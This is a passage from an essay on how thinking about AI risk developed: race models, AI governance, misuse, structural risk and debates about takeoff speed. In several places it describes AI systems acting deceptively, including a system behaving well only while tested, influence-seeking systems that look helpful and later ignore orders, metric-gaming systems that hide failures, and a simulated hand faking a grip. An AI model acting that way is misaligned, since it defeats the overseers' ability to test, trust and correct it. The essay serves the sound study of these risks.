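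Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but not always. With enmity at 0.5, µ at 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56% to 72%. With µ at 5, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%, because among five teams there is nearly always a strong one that can be careful and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They were more cautious about secrecy, since teams that hide their progress find it harder to trust each other and reach agreements.

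The model is very simple, as they acknowledged. All teams dislike each other equally, and the race has no stages at which teams could watch each other and adjust. I put little weight on the exact percentages, or on the advantage of complete ignorance, since real laboratories learn a lot from their rivals' publications and products. But the basic mechanism, by which teams that all prefer a safe outcome to a disaster can still make a disaster likely, doesn't depend on these details.

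The model assumes that every team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts the delay, so no team faces a technical problem it can't solve. It also assumes that nothing bad follows a success, whichever team wins. Competition therefore affects only the first factor in the formula, the chance that the machine is aligned, while the second factor stays at 1. Armstrong and colleagues had found a political cause of misalignment and proposed political remedies, but in their model a good outcome still depended only on alignment.

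The model also helps explain why Yudkowsky had worried so little about races in 2001. His guess that safety would take at most a tenth of the effort corresponds very roughly to a µ of 10. At that value, the model gives two bitter rivals a zero, 1.3% or 9.7% chance of disaster, depending on what they know. How serious a problem races are depends largely on how much effort safety takes, which nobody had measured in 2013.

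### From a question to a field

Three people who already belonged to the small circle around AI risk developed the race model. By 2017 others were joining them. At a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, several participants remarked that "AI strategy", their term for the study of these political questions, was at about the stage technical AI safety had reached two years earlier.

One of the new arrivals was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who had studied the causes of war. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston, he pointed out that most wars are small but the two world wars account for most deaths in battle, so someone who wants to reduce the harm from war should study the largest ones. He applied the same reasoning to AI. In a survey he had helped run, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such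 as human extinction.

Dafoe described two ways to reduce that number. Computer scientists and mathematicians could work on safety, and everyone else could work on strategy. To show why strategy mattered, he offered a conjecture that he called only plausible. Aligning an AI may not be very hard if developers have enough time, because they can test the finished system thoroughly before release, as companies test a drug. Without enough time, it may be almost impossible. If this is right, the most important question is whether developers will have the time and the incentive to run the tests, which depends on how hard they are racing.

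A weakness of the comparison with drugs is that an AI planning the treacherous turn Bostrom described would behave better because it was being tested, which a drug can't do. Extra time would help only if researchers used it to find better tests or to understand what happens inside the system. So Dafoe's case for strategy depended on a fairly optimistic view of the technical problem, much as Shulman and Armstrong's had.

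Recruitment started before anyone had a clear plan. In June 2017, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, promoted researcher Miles Brundage's guide to jobs in AI policy. Wiblin's accompanying interview, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), raised questions such as who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy.

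Three months later Carrick Flynn, who recruited for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, explained why most applicants would have to wait. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn (2017) argued that the field mainly lacked people who could do "disentanglement research", which means taking a confused mass of questions and finding ones that others can study. He named Bostrom as an excellent example of someone who could. Flynn had tried it himself and failed, and he knew of no way to spot talent for it except past success.

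Flynn thought most practical policy work had to stop until this work was further along. He didn't know whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory, for example, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He thought guessing was dangerous, because it is hard to reverse a law soon after campaigning for it and much easier to start an arms race than to end one. He advised people to study, build a career and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that many could act quickly once the direction was clear. He mentioned only in passing that waiting had a drawback. Policy in many areas becomes hard to change once it has a direction, and governments and companies were not going to wait for a few researchers in Oxford. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

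Flynn's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute soon became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with Dafoe as its director. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (May 2018), he described the group as "almost a dozen" people. He thought AI governance had started about two years behind AI safety because AI researchers were closer to the technology and saw the problem before social scientists and policymakers did. In 2019 Georgetown University in Washington opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which was much closer to government. Some researchers belonged to both. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2019*, for example, Remco Zwetsloot was affiliated with both and wrote for CSET on how the United States could keep its AI talent.

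GovAI's early projects included surveys of American public opinion and studies of China's AI policy. Several developed ideas that earlier writers had only sketched. One team turned Bostrom's suggestion of a profit-sharing promise into a detailed proposal called the Windfall Clause. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe examined whether new technology favours attackers or defenders. In simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, they found that extra investment helps the attacker when both sides spend little and the defender when both spend a lot.

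Dafoe was wary of the phrase "arms race" even though races were one of his main subjects. Newspapers around the world had reported Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe pointed out to Wiblin and Harris that Putin had apparently made it off the cuff, while talking to students about their science projects. Putin had also said that Russia would share its AI with other countries. But a government that thinks its rival believes they are in a race has a reason to start racing, even if it sees no military value in the technology, so researchers who warn about a race can help start one.

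### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe circulated a research agenda for the new field in July 2017 and released version 1.0 in August 2018 as *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). The agenda distinguished the field from AI safety, which is about how developers build AI. AI governance aims to maximize the chance that the people who build and use AI have the incentives, time, training and support they need to act for humanity's benefit.

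He asked readers to imagine that, a year from then, a leading laboratory realises that a big push could bring superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. These fields might include hacking, persuasion, lie detection or AI research. The laboratory would not know which ability would come first or how to build it safely. The field's job was to work out, before this happened, what the laboratory should do, whom it should tell and what advice a government should get.

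The agenda groups the questions into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers how fast AI might progress, how to measure and forecast that progress, and how difficult safety will be. The second, AI politics, covers what companies, governments and the public are likely to do in pursuit of their own interests, including subjects such as surveillance, unemployment, trade, and ways to avoid or end a race. The third, AI ideal governance, covers what people should build if they manage to cooperate, including which values a global institution should serve and how it should make decisions. In an earlier draft, which Flynn quoted, Dafoe had four clusters and compared the whole task to building a new city.

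AI safety is one of nine numbered topics in the agenda, and it falls under the technical landscape, as something that people in governance need to understand. We shouldn't read too much into this, because an agenda for governance research will naturally be mostly about governance. The list of dangers is better evidence of a change in view. Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Surveillance, lie detection, tailored persuasion and autonomous weapons could let a small elite hold power for good. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that many authoritarian governments had fallen because soldiers refused to fire on citizens, and that robots might not refuse.
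- **War between great powers, probably nuclear.** One state might attack because it expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI, or a crisis might escalate faster than people can manage.
- **Superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values.** This is the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about. Dafoe added that it is probably much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, and he cited the 2013 model.
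- **Value erosion from competition.** Even if people escape the first three, each actor may face a choice, again and again, between what it ultimately cares about and what it must do to keep up with the others.

Value erosion is the least familiar of these, and it works slowly. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One puts everything it can into growth and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends part of its income on leisure, art and care for the old, and grows by 4%. After 200 years the first economy is nearly seven times as large. If size brings military power, the second country has to copy the first or depend on its goodwill. This can happen without anyone planning it, and AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask would speed it up. Bostrom's multipolar chapter contains a similar worry, but in Dafoe's agenda it is one of the four main dangers.

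Only misaligned superhuman systems belong clearly to the first factor in the formula. The other dangers could ruin the future even if every machine obeyed its owner. Yudkowsky's answer, that an aligned superintelligence would deal with such dangers, works only if civilisation gets that far in reasonable shape, and a nuclear war in the 2030s could come first. Dafoe argued in his interview with Wiblin and Harris that the AI of 2018 might already be enough to cause some of the damage. Even without better algorithms, governments with more data, sensors and computers might be able to watch whole populations or find most of the submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

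Reducing some of the four dangers can also make another worse. A single world authority would end arms races, great-power war and the pressure to sacrifice everything to growth, but it would also be the most dangerous institution for a would-be dictator to seize. Yudkowsky could ignore this problem when he imagined a singleton, because he assumed that the machine in charge would have good values and need no one to watch it. Once people or states are in charge, someone has to design checks on their power, which is part of what Dafoe meant by ideal governance.

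### Are the right institutions enough?

Dafoe saw all four dangers as negative externalities, harms that fall mostly on people who didn't cause them. A company that takes a risk with a dangerous system gets the profit if things go well, while people in other countries and later generations bear most of the loss if they don't. Markets and separate national governments both handle such cases badly. He concluded that building the right institutions, in which he included norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks. Without them, it might take a "technical miracle" to get through safely.

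Dafoe's view nearly reverses the older one, though both assume that one achievement would bring the others with it. Yudkowsky had hoped that a small group would solve alignment and that the resulting machine would then handle politics. Dafoe hoped that people would get the politics right and that good institutions would get alignment solved, by giving researchers enough time and money and by stopping anyone from releasing an unsafe system early.

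Whether institutions would be sufficient depends on the technical problem. If researchers can solve alignment in twenty calm years, an institution that secures those years has done most of what is needed. If they can't solve it, or can't tell when they have, an institution can prevent a disaster only by forbidding superintelligence for as long as necessary. Assuming that the "right" institutions would impose such a ban makes the claim that they are sufficient true almost by definition, but leaves most of the difficulty unaddressed.

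The claim that institutions are necessary is easier to defend, at least for three of the four dangers. A cheap and reliable method of alignment would be a technical miracle of the kind Dafoe mentioned. Even careless teams would use it, because they would gain nothing by leaving it out, and the race to build AI would become much less dangerous. But it would not stop a dictator from buying obedient police robots or settle a crisis between two nuclear powers. Only someone who expects the first aligned machine to take over and use its power well can say that the method would be enough. So this disagreement again depends on whether there will be a singleton. If many companies and states share power for decades instead, they will need rules whatever goals their machines have.

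Dafoe hedged the claim with "plausibly" and "close to". Elsewhere in the agenda, he wrote that his focus on extreme risks didn't necessarily mean he thought they were likely or mattered most. He also declined to rank the topics, because he thought researchers should specialise in whatever suited them. He thanked Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shulman for comments, so the new field was not a rebellion against the old one, though this doesn't mean that they agreed with him.

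### Malicious use

In 2018 a group led by Brundage published a report on the malicious use of AI, which the Oxford group had largely prepared. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* describes it as a survey of the security threats that malicious uses of AI could pose, with proposals for forecasting, preventing and reducing them. More than fifty news outlets covered it, including the BBC and *The New York Times*.

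The threats described in this research did not require superintelligence. A criminal could use generated text to send thousands of people convincing fraudulent messages, each tailored to its recipient. A political group could spread fake video of an opponent. Someone could combine a cheap drone with navigation and target-recognition software to build a self-guided bomb.

Alignment in the narrow sense doesn't prevent misuse, and it can make it worse, because a program that faithfully does what it is told is more useful to a terrorist than one that misunderstands its user. Developers can build systems that refuse harmful requests, but a system that refuses is disobeying its user on behalf of someone else, and it matters who that is. A refusal also protects no one if the attacker can get a similar system that doesn't refuse.

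Researchers concerned about misuse also had to consider that publishing their work might help attackers. In computer security, revealing a flaw often helps defenders because they can usually fix it. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe argued, in a paper that GovAI listed among its work for 2019, that we can't assume the same for AI research. People's tendency to believe a convincing fake, for example, may have no fix. Researchers who worry mainly about misaligned machines might want laboratories to share as much as possible about how their systems work, so that outsiders can look for faults, while those who worry mainly about misuse might want laboratories to share less. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously has to weigh one against the other, and solving alignment would not settle that trade-off.

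### Accidents, misuse and structure

By early 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided the risks into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal because it draws attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a careless engineer or a malicious user. They argued that AI can also change people's circumstances so that sensible people with well-functioning machines make dangerous choices, and called this structural risk.

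Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is safe from attack as long as it could still strike back, and for this it relies on missiles that the enemy can't find, such as those on submarines and mobile launchers. Suppose a rival uses AI to analyse satellite images and sensor data, and becomes able to track most of those missiles. In a crisis, the first country would fear losing its weapons if it waited. It may escalate early even if it doesn't want war, and its rival knows this and so has a reason to move even earlier. A war could follow in which no AI system took part in the fighting. Every program that analysed the images would have worked as its makers intended, and the officers who bought them would have been trying to defend their country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this scenario, which neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes, as a possibility rather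 than a prediction.

They compared it with the railways before the First World War. According to a well-known account that historians still debate, European armies depended on interlocking train timetables that forced them to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In this account, the timetables helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains worked as intended.

Competition, in turn, affects how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected the United States to hand certain military decisions to machines only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the machines' speed. If one of these weapons malfunctioned, it would look like an accident. Better engineering would make such an accident less likely, but so would an agreement between the United States and its adversaries not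 to deploy the weapons.

If a risk is structural, better behaviour by a single person or organisation would hardly change it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. In the race model, with µ at 1 and ten bitter rivals who know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 0.90, and it falls only to 0.89 if one team drops out. With only two teams, one withdrawal lowers it from 0.50 to zero. How structural a risk is therefore depends on how many actors there are, and if only two or three laboratories are near the front, one company's decision can matter a great deal.

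Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the discussion of AI policy, because these scholars study how wars and other disasters come about without anyone wanting them. They also wanted more work on shared norms and institutions, since no country can fix such a problem alone. They admitted that this is difficult. Countries have to agree on what the problem is and which behavior is unacceptable, and they need ways to detect and punish violations. A legislature or a court can impose a rule on every company in its country, but no comparable authority exists above states.

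Structural risk can lower either factor in the formula. A race that leads developers to skip safety tests lowers the chance of alignment, while AI that upsets the nuclear balance lowers the chance that everything else goes right. The three categories also overlap, because most disasters involve some mixture of bad incentives, carelessness and ill will. People have since argued about the blame that each word implies. Commenting on a forum post titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought that "structural", rather than "accident", suggested nobody in particular had done wrong.

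## Doubts about a sudden jump in capability, 2018–2020

Dafoe and his colleagues added new dangers to the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described, but they mostly did not challenge the original argument. Between 2018 and 2020, several people who worked on AI risk themselves questioned its first step, the expectation that one system would suddenly leap ahead of all the others. Hanson had objected to the same step ten years earlier, but with far less influence.

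### What the argument needs the jump for

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) made clear that Bostrom's case depends on a discontinuity, a leap in capability far above the earlier trend. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a system must be far ahead of both humans and every other AI system. If progress is gradual, the second-best system is usually only a little worse than the best, and the owners of the next few systems can resist together.

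The treacherous turn and the claim that humanity gets only one chance also depend on a sudden jump in capability. If progress were gradual, developers could learn from weaker systems and detect deception by those that were not yet good at it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes sudden progress from fast progress, since growth can follow a smooth curve and still be very rapid. Suppose two laboratories are on the same curve, one six months behind the other. If capability, on whatever measure, doubles every two years, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64. A decisive lead is therefore possible without a discontinuity, but it requires very fast growth or a long head start.

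### Christiano on takeoff speeds

In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano proposed a test that both sides could accept. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before anyone built a superintelligence. People who expected a fast takeoff imagined that the world would still be much like that of 2018 shortly before someone took control of it.

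Christiano's basic argument was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. So before anyone builds a machine that can do all of a scientist's work, someone will probably build one that does most of it, or does all of it at ten times the cost. That machine would already be very valuable and would speed up research. He thought most technologies had developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

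He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. If an excellent AI can improve itself quickly, a mediocre one can improve itself slowly, and the mediocre one comes first. Likewise, if just training a larger model would produce a huge leap, someone would already have trained a slightly smaller one and got most of the benefit.

Christiano thought the best argument on the other side was Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. He replied that evolution selected for whatever helped individuals have offspring, not for science or technology, and that the ability to go to the Moon was almost a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system as useful as they can, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. This reply is good if usefulness improves steadily as developers work on it, but weaker if some important ability,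 such as doing original research without help, stays out of reach until several other abilities are in place.

Christiano wasn't certain, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the essay in September 2021, when Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage.

### Losing control without a jump

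Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but still worried about alignment. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways things could go wrong if people fail to align AI with their intentions, neither of which requires a single machine to pull ahead of the rest.

The first is about measurement. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what they think. Suppose a city gives its police AI systems that aim to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first the systems do this by preventing crime. As they get more capable, they find easier methods, such as hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. Officials notice and choose a better measure, and the systems learn to exploit that one as well.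 Eventually the arrangement is too complicated for officials to repair by themselves, so they need other AI systems to design the measures, and those systems also pursue something easy to measure.

The same happens in companies, investment and legislation. People may sense that something has gone wrong, but a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and for a while everyone does get richer. Christiano, who called this scenario "going out with a whimper", admitted that its early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that humans had lost control.

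The other story concerns systems that seek influence. Developers keep whichever systems score well in training. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because a good score gets it deployed. Christiano was somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to score well for the sake of influence. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. It would then be hard to remove, because rewarding systems for seeming nice makes seeming nice the best way to gain influence.

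For years such systems would provide useful services and behave well. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack might cause some of them to fail. Their failures would disrupt others, and at some point humans would be unable to recover. From then on, the remaining influence-seekers would have nothing to gain from cooperating. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

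Christiano therefore dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but still treated alignment as the central problem. He added that with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. The first story depends on competition as well as on misaligned systems, since fear of falling behind keeps countries from stopping. But if researchers could build machines that pursued what their owners really intended, both stories would be much less plausible.

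Paul Christiano kept alignment central without expecting disaster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He said he had made the number up, and that it would be higher if advanced AI came soon.

### Garfinkel's doubts

Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Dafoe in Oxford, was more sceptical and also doubted several of the other arguments. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) distinguished the importance of a change from the leverage people have over it. Someone in England in 1780 might have realised that industry would change the world without having any idea how to make it turn out better for people today. He thought that AI might increase the risk of war, but that nobody had done enough research to know, and that even a fairly large war might have little effect on the very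 distant future. He also doubted that anyone would soon make irreversible decisions about AI, because few human choices, apart from the major religions, have lasted for thousands of years.

He had several objections to the classic argument that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy civilisation. In the usual story, someone receives a very capable machine and then gives it a goal, such as making paperclips, which it pursues literally, with disastrous results. In machine learning, developers usually choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as it trains on that. The story also assumes that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, but machines had already learned to recognise faces, which no one can define precisely either.

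*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) gives a much longer version of these objections. In it, Garfinkel said that most accounts assume a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI stays narrow and has little effect until, within a day or a month, one system appears that can do everything a human mind can. He thought it more likely that AI systems would take over more tasks each year and gradually become more general. In that case, by the time one system could do everything a person can, AI systems would already have surpassed people at most tasks, and the world would look very different.

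If AI capabilities grew gradually, Garfinkel argued, people would see trouble coming and could prepare, though he conceded that they had prepared badly for climate change. They would also see minor failures before major ones. He mentioned a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grip an object and learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to touch the object. Researchers who catch such crude deception can test remedies long before a system is dangerous, and may have better AI tools to help them.

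He also objected to judging how likely a machine is to have bad goals by the share of possible goals that are bad. Engineers don't build aeroplanes with open windows, even though most possible designs would leave at least one open.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a forum discussion after the interview, Garfinkel put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was lower than most of his colleagues would say, but still high enough to justify a lot of work. A commenter noted that GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year, seemed to be a counterexample to his point about goals and capabilities developing together. The criticism was fair, because developers now usually train a language model on enormous amounts of text first and shape its behaviour afterwards. This is closer to the old story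 of a machine that becomes capable before it is given a goal.

Garfinkel's scepticism leads to a multi-condition view in a different way from Dafoe's agenda. Dafoe thought several dangers were serious, whereas Garfinkel thought the arguments for all of them were unfinished. This left Garfinkel little reason to believe that alignment was nearly the whole problem, but he didn't claim that something else was worse.

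### Drexler and superintelligence without an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but questioned what form it would take. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including the tasks in AI research. Each advance would speed up the next, possibly by a great deal. But the improvement would come from a large collection of specialised tools, much as it comes from a whole research industry today, and no single machine would need to rewrite itself or have goals of its own.

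He called the result comprehensive AI services. One service might translate languages, another might design engines, and others would develop new services on request. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, physics and psychology, but it would only translate text, not pursue goals in the wider world. Because the systems that develop a service would be separate from the service, developers could test a stable product before releasing it. They could also build agents that pursue goals over long periods, but reaching superintelligence would not require such agents.

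One objection is that competition would favour agents anyway. Drexler thought senior decision-makers would keep the important choices for themselves, since a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest it as an option, and quality matters more than speed in strategy. In the discussion with Garfinkel, a reader argued that if a human coordinates a hundred narrow systems, replacing that human with something smarter and faster would make the group more effective. Garfinkel found this plausible but was not sure. Drexler's answer works best where there is time to think, as in city planning, and least well in a fast-moving war or market. Since 2019, developers have also put much more effort into general-purpose systems than his account would suggest.

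Of these three critics, Drexler moved furthest from alignment as the central question. He concluded that problems about what advanced AI might choose to do are relatively tractable, which leaves the question of what people might choose to do with it. The services could empower criminals or hostile states, produce addictive products, or help someone build a dangerous agent. He thought even such an agent need not be a disaster if others had already used equally capable services to build strong defences. He was more optimistic than Bostrom about the first factor in the formula and thought the second deserved more attention.

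### Six arguments for one conclusion

By this time people who agreed that AI safety was important often had quite different reasons. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noticed this at a conference in January 2019 and separated the reasons in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He found six, any one of which a person could believe without the others:

1. A superintelligence will pursue its goal single-mindedly, nobody can write down human values exactly, and it will improve too quickly for anyone to correct it.
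2. Even if people knew exactly what they wanted a machine to do, they don't know how to build one that really tries to do it.
3. AI systems will come to run the economy, and competition will stop people from slowing down to align them while they still can.
4. No human can safely hold absolute power over very long periods, so even a machine that carries out a kind person's values could produce a bad future.
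5. People could use obedient AI to invent terrible weapons, establish a lasting dictatorship or run huge projects with too little oversight.
6. AI will change the world so much that it is worth working out how to steer it, even without knowing what would go wrong.

Only the first of these needs a very fast increase in capability. The worries about absolute power and misuse would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely.

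Ngo wasn't sure that having so many arguments was a good sign. If people keep their conclusion while their reasons for it change, they may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. Garfinkel had warned about this in his 2018 talk and called it "justification drift". But Ngo also offered an innocent explanation, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, one person might have feared deliberate use, another an accident, and a third the effect on international politics, and all three would have been right to worry.

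Adamczewski's May 2019 essay was the first direct account of the change. He wrote that the case in *Superintelligence* focuses on alignment, assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Christiano and Katja Grace, another researcher who doubted sudden jumps, dropped the assumption of a discontinuity and kept the focus on alignment. Adamczewski thought they were undecided whether the resulting harm would count as existential. Writers on misuse, great-power war and value erosion dropped the focus on alignment as well, and the harms they described were rarely existential.

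Adamczewski's main complaint was that the newer arguments were much less detailed. Bostrom had written a book to make his, while most of the later ones took up a few blog posts. Garfinkel shared this discomfort and told Lempel and colleagues that he wouldn't advocate spending millions of dollars on the strength of posts like these. Readers who had found a flaw in Bostrom's argument had nothing equally thorough to turn to, though neither Adamczewski nor Garfinkel thought its detail made it correct. Adamczewski also often couldn't tell which argument actually motivated the people working on AI.

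The old and new arguments were also less separate than his scheme suggests. One commenter on the essay thought many people had always considered a sudden jump unlikely, but had prepared for it because it would be so dangerous. Another pointed out that arms races, one of the newer concerns, depend on competitors who expect a sudden lead. A government that believes progress will be gradual has less reason to cut corners to finish a few months early.

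### Would gradual progress be safe?

Gradual progress offers the hope that people will notice misalignment early and correct it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who replied to Adamczewski, doubted that noticing would be enough. An early system might be visibly misaligned and hard to fix, but still useful because it is "aligned enough" for the work it does. Its owners would then keep using it, and later, much more capable systems might inherit the fault. Shah still expected people to deal with the problem eventually, but he described this as general faith in humanity, since he knew of no specific account of how they would do it.

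Early warnings might not lead to agreement either. Another commenter imagined years or even decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement around the world about what to do. In this scenario, some countries ban the research, and others speed it up because they think smarter systems will help with alignment. Christiano also worried that if developers succeed in suppressing every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten people into acting, and the next failure could be too large to survive.

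Gradual change can also be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined a society that has delegated its work to the equivalent of a hundred billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop any attempt to replace them. This outcome depends on the gap between AI systems and humans, which can grow very wide without any one system being much better than the next.

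Many competing systems would not necessarily keep each other in check either. Garfinkel agreed that a world full of badly misaligned systems would be an existential risk, and remarked that endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out. He thought gradual progress would help by letting people learn from mistakes, but most of the systems still had to be safe. How much people can learn depends on how long the gradual progress lasts. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that AI would need only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. Although this progress would be continuous, it could outpace legislatures, which often take longer than three years to pass a law.

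Without a sudden jump in capability, alignment is easier but still necessary. Yudkowsky's reason for leaving the problems of war, tyranny and later technologies to the first aligned machine also no longer applies.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has partly revived the fast-takeoff premise. AI systems now do much of the programming at leading AI companies and a growing share of the research, so the feedback loop that I. J. Good described is no longer hypothetical. But several rival companies automated this work gradually and at about the same time, which looks more like Drexler's forecast than like a brain in a box. The evidence supports fast progress much better than it supports a jump inside one project. The jump still has defenders, and *Foom and doom 1* argues that anyone who expects smooth progress must be able to name a bottleneck that nobody can remove quickly. World output is also still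 growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so if superintelligence arrives within the next few years, the takeoff could well count as fast by Christiano's definition.

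## Alignment as one requirement among several, 2019–2022

From 2019, some people working on alignment set out the dangers of AI together and asked how many of them an aligned machine would remove. A reader could accept one of Ngo's six arguments for AI safety and reject the other five. But if several are right, people have to avoid several disasters, and avoiding one is little use if another happens.

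### Many ways to fail

In 2019, Wei Dai posted a list of 26 main sources of AI risk, which he had compiled in a couple of hours. He wanted the list to be complete enough that avoiding everything on it would avoid most of the existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. Readers suggested more entries, and in January 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo joined as co-author to keep the list up to date. By August 2021 it had 35 entries.

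Some entries concern the machine itself. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or training may produce a system that pursues a different one. A programmer may also make a mistake, such as putting a minus sign in front of the goal. OpenAI researchers once made a similar mistake while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, and the model learned to write what the raters liked least.

Other entries concern competition. A race to build AI may leave too little time for safety work. Machines that are hard to align may gradually take over the economy because they outperform ones that people can control. AI systems might also threaten one another and carry out the threats.

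Many of Dai's entries describe harm caused by people who have full control of their AI. They might permanently build their current moral opinions into an AI, or cause suffering on a huge scale before they are wise enough to recognise that suffering. A small group might impose its religion or ideology on everyone else. Most of the remaining entries cover other dangers that AI makes possible, such as persuasion tools that ruin public debate, or research tools that let many more people build weapons of mass destruction.

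Avoiding every disaster on such a list means meeting a separate condition for each one. If there are ten independent dangers, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The combined risk is therefore about 40%, even though no single danger looks very alarming. Removing one danger raises the chance of escape only to about 63%.

That calculation depends heavily on the dangers being independent. If all ten had the same cause and always occurred together, the total risk would be 5%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 50%. Dai warned that some of his entries were causes or subcategories of others, so one can't simply multiply 35 probabilities. A longer list also doesn't mean more danger, since listing nuclear and biological war separately turns the single entry "war" into two.

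One reader thought it would be a mistake to look for a separate solution to every entry, and that simple ideas that dealt with several at once were more likely to work on dangers nobody had thought of. Another thought one problem was more basic than the rest. Even if a magic box displayed the true amount of good in the world on a screen, researchers wouldn't know how to build a machine that increased the good rather than one that took over the world and tampered with the camera pointing at the screen. If that problem is hard enough, the other conditions matter little in practice, because people will probably never get far enough to need them.

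### Trying to help and managing to

Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) gave a much shorter breakdown, dividing the task of making AI go well into alignment (in the narrow sense), competence, and coping with the effects of AI. A medical program that tries to cure a patient but misreads the scan is aligned but incompetent. Systems that are both aligned and competent may still have effects that society has to cope with, such as mass unemployment or cheaper weapons.

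Christiano spent most of his time on parts of the alignment branch. He treated it as one of three branches, but his diagram included no probabilities, so we can't tell from it how much of the risk he assigned to each.

Politics also comes into the alignment branch through what Christiano called the alignment tax, the extra time or resources an aligned system requires compared with an equally useful unaligned one. If a company needs twelve months to build an unaligned system and fourteen to build an aligned version, the tax is two months. Researchers can reduce the tax by finding more efficient methods, and governments or agreements between companies can ensure that developers accept the rest. The tax plays much the same role as precautions in the 2013 race model.

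Shah, who summarised the talk, noticed that Christiano applied the tax only to alignment. Competence does not need extra work, since most AI researchers already try to make systems more capable. Shah expected that coping with the effects of AI would also need extra work, though perhaps not technical work.

### One human and one machine, or many of each

Most alignment research at the time concerned one machine and one person, or one group that acted as a unit. Critch thought this was too narrow. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sorted the ways humans might delegate tasks to AI by the number of parties on each side.

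| Type of delegation | Humans | AI systems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single/single | One | One | An investor gives orders to a trading program |
| Single/multi | One | Several | A general uses separate systems for supply, reconnaissance and air defence |
| Multi/single | Several | One | Five countries share a system that manages a river |
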